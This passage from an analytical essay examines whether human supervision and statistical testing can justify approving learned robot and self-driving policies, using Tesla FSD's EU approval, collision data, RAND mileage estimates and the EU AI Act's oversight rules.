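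Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One, much like the delivery robot, picked up a package on a small grid and delivered it. Everyone watched demonstrations, predicted the robot's route in new layouts and received feedback. One group also explained their predictions, and another explained and corrected wrong routes. Neither group predicted significantly better than the people who did neither exercise, either immediately or a day or so later, when 30 of the 39 returned. With 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The difference between the two robots was clearer, as people understood the package-carrying robot much better than the other, which had closer trade-offs between its possible routes. If people struggle with a policy on a six-by-five grid, they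 are unlikely to predict what a vision-language-action model will do after seeing a few demonstrations.

Other results are more encouraging. Heat maps helped many of the 31 students in the study by Greydanus and colleagues recognise the policy that relied on hints, and CW-Net's explanations helped a driver predict what a real car would do. Both kinds of explanation revealed something about the policy's computation that people couldn't see by watching its behaviour. However, the students had time to study the maps, and none of these studies measured whether an explanation helped someone take over in time.

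Research on cars shows why that is a separate question. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded 41 people in a driving simulator as they took over from the automation, and focused on the first few seconds because the risk is higher then. A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer badly, and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measured reaction time separately from the quality of the takeover.

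*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that people in a driving simulation who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This is sensible if the car rarely fails, but it leaves the supervisor less prepared when it does. An explanation that increases trust without helping the supervisor predict what the policy will do could therefore make supervision less safe.

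### Responsibility without control

Supervision works best when the robot can stop safely at any moment. An arm that sorts parts, for example, can pause for a minute without harm. A monitor has to catch the failure before it causes expensive damage, but the person then has time to look, and the correction improves the policy. One person could supervise several such robots without understanding their policies' activations, just as a shop-floor supervisor can stop a machine without knowing how its controller works.

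Critics would reply that many robots can't wait, and that the person is then there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control is held responsible for a machine's failure. In the best-known example, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but warned its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

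The investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, so the case doesn't show that supervision was impossible. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers who stop paying attention. But a company that relies on someone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving can expect that safeguard to fail.

A company could test whether its supervisors have real control by staging failures at unannounced times and counting how many they stop in time. If the monitor detects 90% of failures and the supervisor stops 60% of those before they cause damage, together they prevent 54%. The company should not describe the other 46% as human error.

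## Whether testing is enough to approve a policy nobody can inspect

If neither a proof nor a supervisor can rule out a dangerous failure, whoever approves a robot has to rely on tests. How much they can trust a test result depends first on the number of runs.

### How many runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

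```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05        which gives roughly        p  =  3 / n
```

After 100 runs without a failure, an engineer can say only that the failure rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. A robot that succeeds in 95 of 100 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. To reliably tell a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, an engineer needs more than 400 runs of each, far more than most of the robot studies described so far could carry out. The 99% success rate that Generalist AI reported for GEN-1 still means ten failures in 1,000 runs.

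For cars, the numbers are much larger. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, showing that a driverless car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

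The estimate is outdated in one respect, because customers now do the driving. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with its driving system in 2025. But those miles come after the sale, so an authority can't use them to decide whether to allow the sale.

Robot engineers have found ways to manage with fewer trials. When comparing two policies, Snyder and colleagues (2025) check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using a rule that allows for the repeated checking. Badithela and colleagues (2025) add simulated runs and use real ones to correct the simulator:

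```
estimate  =  average success in many simulated runs
             +  average of (real result − simulated result) in paired runs
```

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the simulator gives the wrong result in 4% of the paired runs, equally often in each direction. Then 100 real runs, each paired with a simulated run, estimate the success rate as precisely as 225 real runs alone. The reduction in the experiments was smaller, at around a fifth to a quarter of the real runs.

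Comparing paired real and simulated runs helps with common failures but not rare ones. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 paired runs will contain no real failure, in which case testers can't check whether the simulator reproduces it.

### When the tests don't match the use

The formula assumes independent runs under the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose an engineer runs a robot ten times in each of ten kitchens. If success depends entirely on the kitchen, the 100 runs count as only ten independent results, and if none fails, they show only that the robot fails in fewer than about 26% of kitchens.

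The mix of conditions matters just as much, as it did for TaxiNet in bright and dark images. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs by day and once in 10 at dusk, and a fifth of its runs are at dusk, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%, about twenty times the daytime rate. More daytime tests would not reveal this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the daytime rate.

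One response is scenario testing, in which engineers list the conditions that could matter, test each one enough times to estimate its failure rate, and weight the results by how common each condition is in use. Three hundred runs at dusk without a failure would show a failure rate below 1% at dusk, even if the robot rarely works then. But the tests cover only the conditions that engineers think to list.

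A software update can invalidate more test results for a learned policy than for a conventional program. When programmers change the parking function of a conventional program, they can often show that the braking function is unchanged and keep its test results. Retraining a network can change every weight, and nobody can tell which weights handle braking, so strictly speaking the count of test runs without a failure goes back to zero.

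An authority can also keep monitoring a system after approving it. The evidence then comes from real conditions, and each update produces its own record, but other people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### How the EU approves driverless cars

Authorities that approve vehicles already face such decisions. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, analyses Regulation 2022/1426, the first European approval framework for automated driving systems. Older vehicle rules assume that an authority can inspect a part or test it in a laboratory. Eriksson argues that neither is enough for a car whose behaviour emerges from its encounters with traffic, and identifies three changes in the regulation.

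First, the regulation limits where and when a system may drive, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. The version the Commission adopted in 2022 covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. Narrow limits make it easier to test a system in the conditions where it will be used. Second, authorities test how the whole system behaves in set scenarios and don't examine how each component works. Third, testing moves onto public roads and continues after the cars are on sale.

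Eriksson concludes that approval under this regulation never settles the risks, and that the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". That description is fair, but going by the RAND figures, nobody could settle the risk of a fatal crash beforehand, so the alternative seems to be having no such cars at all. The regulation at least keeps the experiment small by limiting the cars' area and routes.

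### Tesla's application

European governments are now considering Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and crosses junctions on almost any road. Because the driver watches and remains legally responsible, FSD counts as driver assistance and comes under a different set of rules, UN Regulation 171.

Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it compiled for regulators, describes a camera-based neural network that learned to imitate good human driving, and calls the network incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla asked for five exemptions. Under these, the car could start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, even if the monitoring system had just found the driver inattentive. It could also corner harder than the rules allow and exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

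EU law permits such exemptions for new technology if the applicant shows at least the same level of safety, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, accepted Tesla's case on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports 18 months of assessment, with more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

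These tests are substantial but too small to measure collision rates. Tesla reports that its own engineers drove 793,000 miles (1.28 million kilometres) in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. For that distance, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.4 collisions per million kilometres. Ordinary Tesla drivers in Europe have about 0.5, so the system could have a collision rate nearly five times theirs and still produce this record.

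Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical event. Many of these were repeated encounters with the same traffic lights and crossings, so they are weaker evidence than 230,000 different scenarios would be. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, failing about one in 90.

### What the collision figures show

Customer data is more informative. *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* (Reuters) gives the number of collisions between April and August in the first five countries to allow the system, and *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) adds the distances. The comparison is with manually driven Teslas that had their active safety features on.

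| Road | With FSD | Driven manually | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 3 collisions in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 |

Tesla advertised that manual drivers had 4.1 times as many collisions per kilometre as cars using FSD. However, 64% of the FSD distance was on motorways, where collisions are rarer, compared with 45% of the manual distance. On the same mix of roads, manual drivers would have had about 40 collisions in 102 million kilometres, which makes the ratio 3.4. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5.

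Tesla's ratio has changed as the data has grown, from 3.5 in June to 5.2 in July and 4.1 in September. The June figures in Alvarez's *Netherlands* (2026) include a claim that FSD was 3.4 times safer on motorways, based on no collisions in 16.6 million kilometres. By the formula, that record implies a rate below 0.18 collisions per million kilometres, compared with 0.24 for manual driving in the later data. It therefore supported only a claim of "at least 1.3 times safer".

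Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference, and comparing Teslas with other Teslas is much fairer than the comparison in the company's American advertising. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla had compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with an American crash rate that included far milder accidents and much older cars. RDW replied that it doesn't rely on marketing claims.

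Selection bias is a more serious problem. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch the system off in snow or near roadworks, the figures for manual driving include the kilometres where a crash is most likely. Tesla could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers the time and place of each trip, so that they could compare driving with the system on and off on the same road in the same weather.

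The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. Even if none of the 12 collisions was fatal, 102 million kilometres of driving would only show that the death rate is below about 29 per billion kilometres, which is more than four times the American human rate that RAND used. By September, European customers were driving about a million kilometres a day with the system. At that pace, they would need about 15 months without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles, and Tesla would probably have updated the software by then.

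Above all, the collision rate measures the network and the driver together. When a driver brakes for a red light that the car was about to run, the car's mistake doesn't add to the collision rate. Tesla argues that the system's safety doesn't depend on flawless manoeuvres, because driver monitoring and education are part of it. That is a reasonable case for approving a supervised system, but the collision rate can't justify removing the driver later.

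### Objections to the approval

In June, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), an advocacy group in Brussels, urged ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered the council's questions. It pointed out that no public evidence showed a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires, that American authorities were investigating the system, and that nobody had shown how attentive drivers remain after months of use. RDW had declined to publish the safety data because it was commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not check the Dutch conclusion. Tesla partly met this objection by releasing its dashboard in September, but RDW's own test results remain confidential.

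RDW states that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. This weakens ETSC's argument from the American investigations and Tesla's evidence equally, since most of the studies in the dashboard use North American data.

Conditions also differ within Europe. newmobility.news' *Tesla’s European FSD rollout hits French resistance over safety risks* (2026) describes a reported warning from Flemish officials after three cars had covered about 5,000 kilometres in Belgium. The system had trouble with Belgian road signs, lane markings and railway crossings, and drivers had to intervene. The Flemish minister recognised the approval anyway, citing the much larger Dutch programme, although testing in the Netherlands can't show how the car handles Belgian level crossings.

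Traficom focused on the driver. It calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's primary means of managing risk. It notes that the system often reacts faster than a person, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, and it may already be turning. Traficom still views the system positively overall and doesn't dispute its safety benefits.

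Tesla's evidence that drivers stay attentive is less reassuring than it looks. In North America, the monitoring system issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of lane changes, but that is nearly 13 million out of 513 million. The system also fails to detect some inattentive drivers. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that owners have defeated it with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves.

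### The vote in December

Governments have already obtained changes to the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres per hour. These changes probably make the car safer, but the collision data from April to August comes from an earlier version.

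Twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval by the beginning of December, with Italy among the most recent. Germany's transport minister supports approval across the EU, while France opposed the system in July as it then stood. A committee of national representatives may vote on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi reports that the Commission still thinks technical changes are necessary, and that the national approvals would expire after six months if the proposal failed.

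ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) points out that if the Commission grants the exemption, it must start adapting the general rules, so a closed-door vote on Tesla's product effectively sets policy for all manufacturers.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

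The act treats a robot's AI as high-risk mainly if the AI is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and other EU law requires an independent assessment of that product. A surgical robot's AI could qualify, but a policy that folds laundry may not if a separate conventional system limits the arm's force. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to regulate AI in machinery, including most industrial robots, mainly through machinery law. Cars come under vehicle law, and the Commission only has to take the act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

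An amendment in July 2026 also postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include most of the robots the act covers.

Since July 2026, the EU has required new cars to have a camera that watches the driver's face (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). The week that requirement took effect, the head of NHTSA, the American road safety agency, questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls.

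### Checking before or after the sale

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. Tesla therefore didn't need approval like the Dutch one to sell FSD in the United States. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall. It has two open investigations of FSD, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras don't have a clear view.

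The American approach produces evidence sooner, but by putting at risk people who never agreed to take part. The United States also has independent federal crash investigators, an advantage ETSC would like Europe to copy. In March 2026, these investigators linked drivers' overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. Europe has no equivalent body that examines these systems in service, although its approvals increasingly depend on what happens after the sale.

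### Whether the law asks for an explanation

None of these rules requires a company to explain how its network reaches a decision. The exemption procedure requires equivalent safety, and Tesla answered with collision rates and test drives. Regulation 2022/1426 requires tests of the whole system's behaviour. The AI Act comes closest because overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, but a company could probably comply with a manual that lists known failures and a button that stops the robot. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, such as a rejected loan, but that right would seldom apply to the movement of a robot arm.

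Demanding a full explanation now would be a mistake because nobody could supply one for a network of this size. Companies might instead submit fluent reasons that have no effect on what the robot does, like some of those DeepThinkVLA generated about its gripper.

An authority could ask for a narrower test, in which it takes recordings of a car stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing, edits the pedestrian out, and checks whether the network still plans to stop. If it does, the car may be reacting to the painted stripes and might not stop for someone who steps into the road elsewhere. Thousands of successful runs at marked crossings would not reveal this. The test requires access to the software but no understanding of its weights, and the authority could repeat it after every update.
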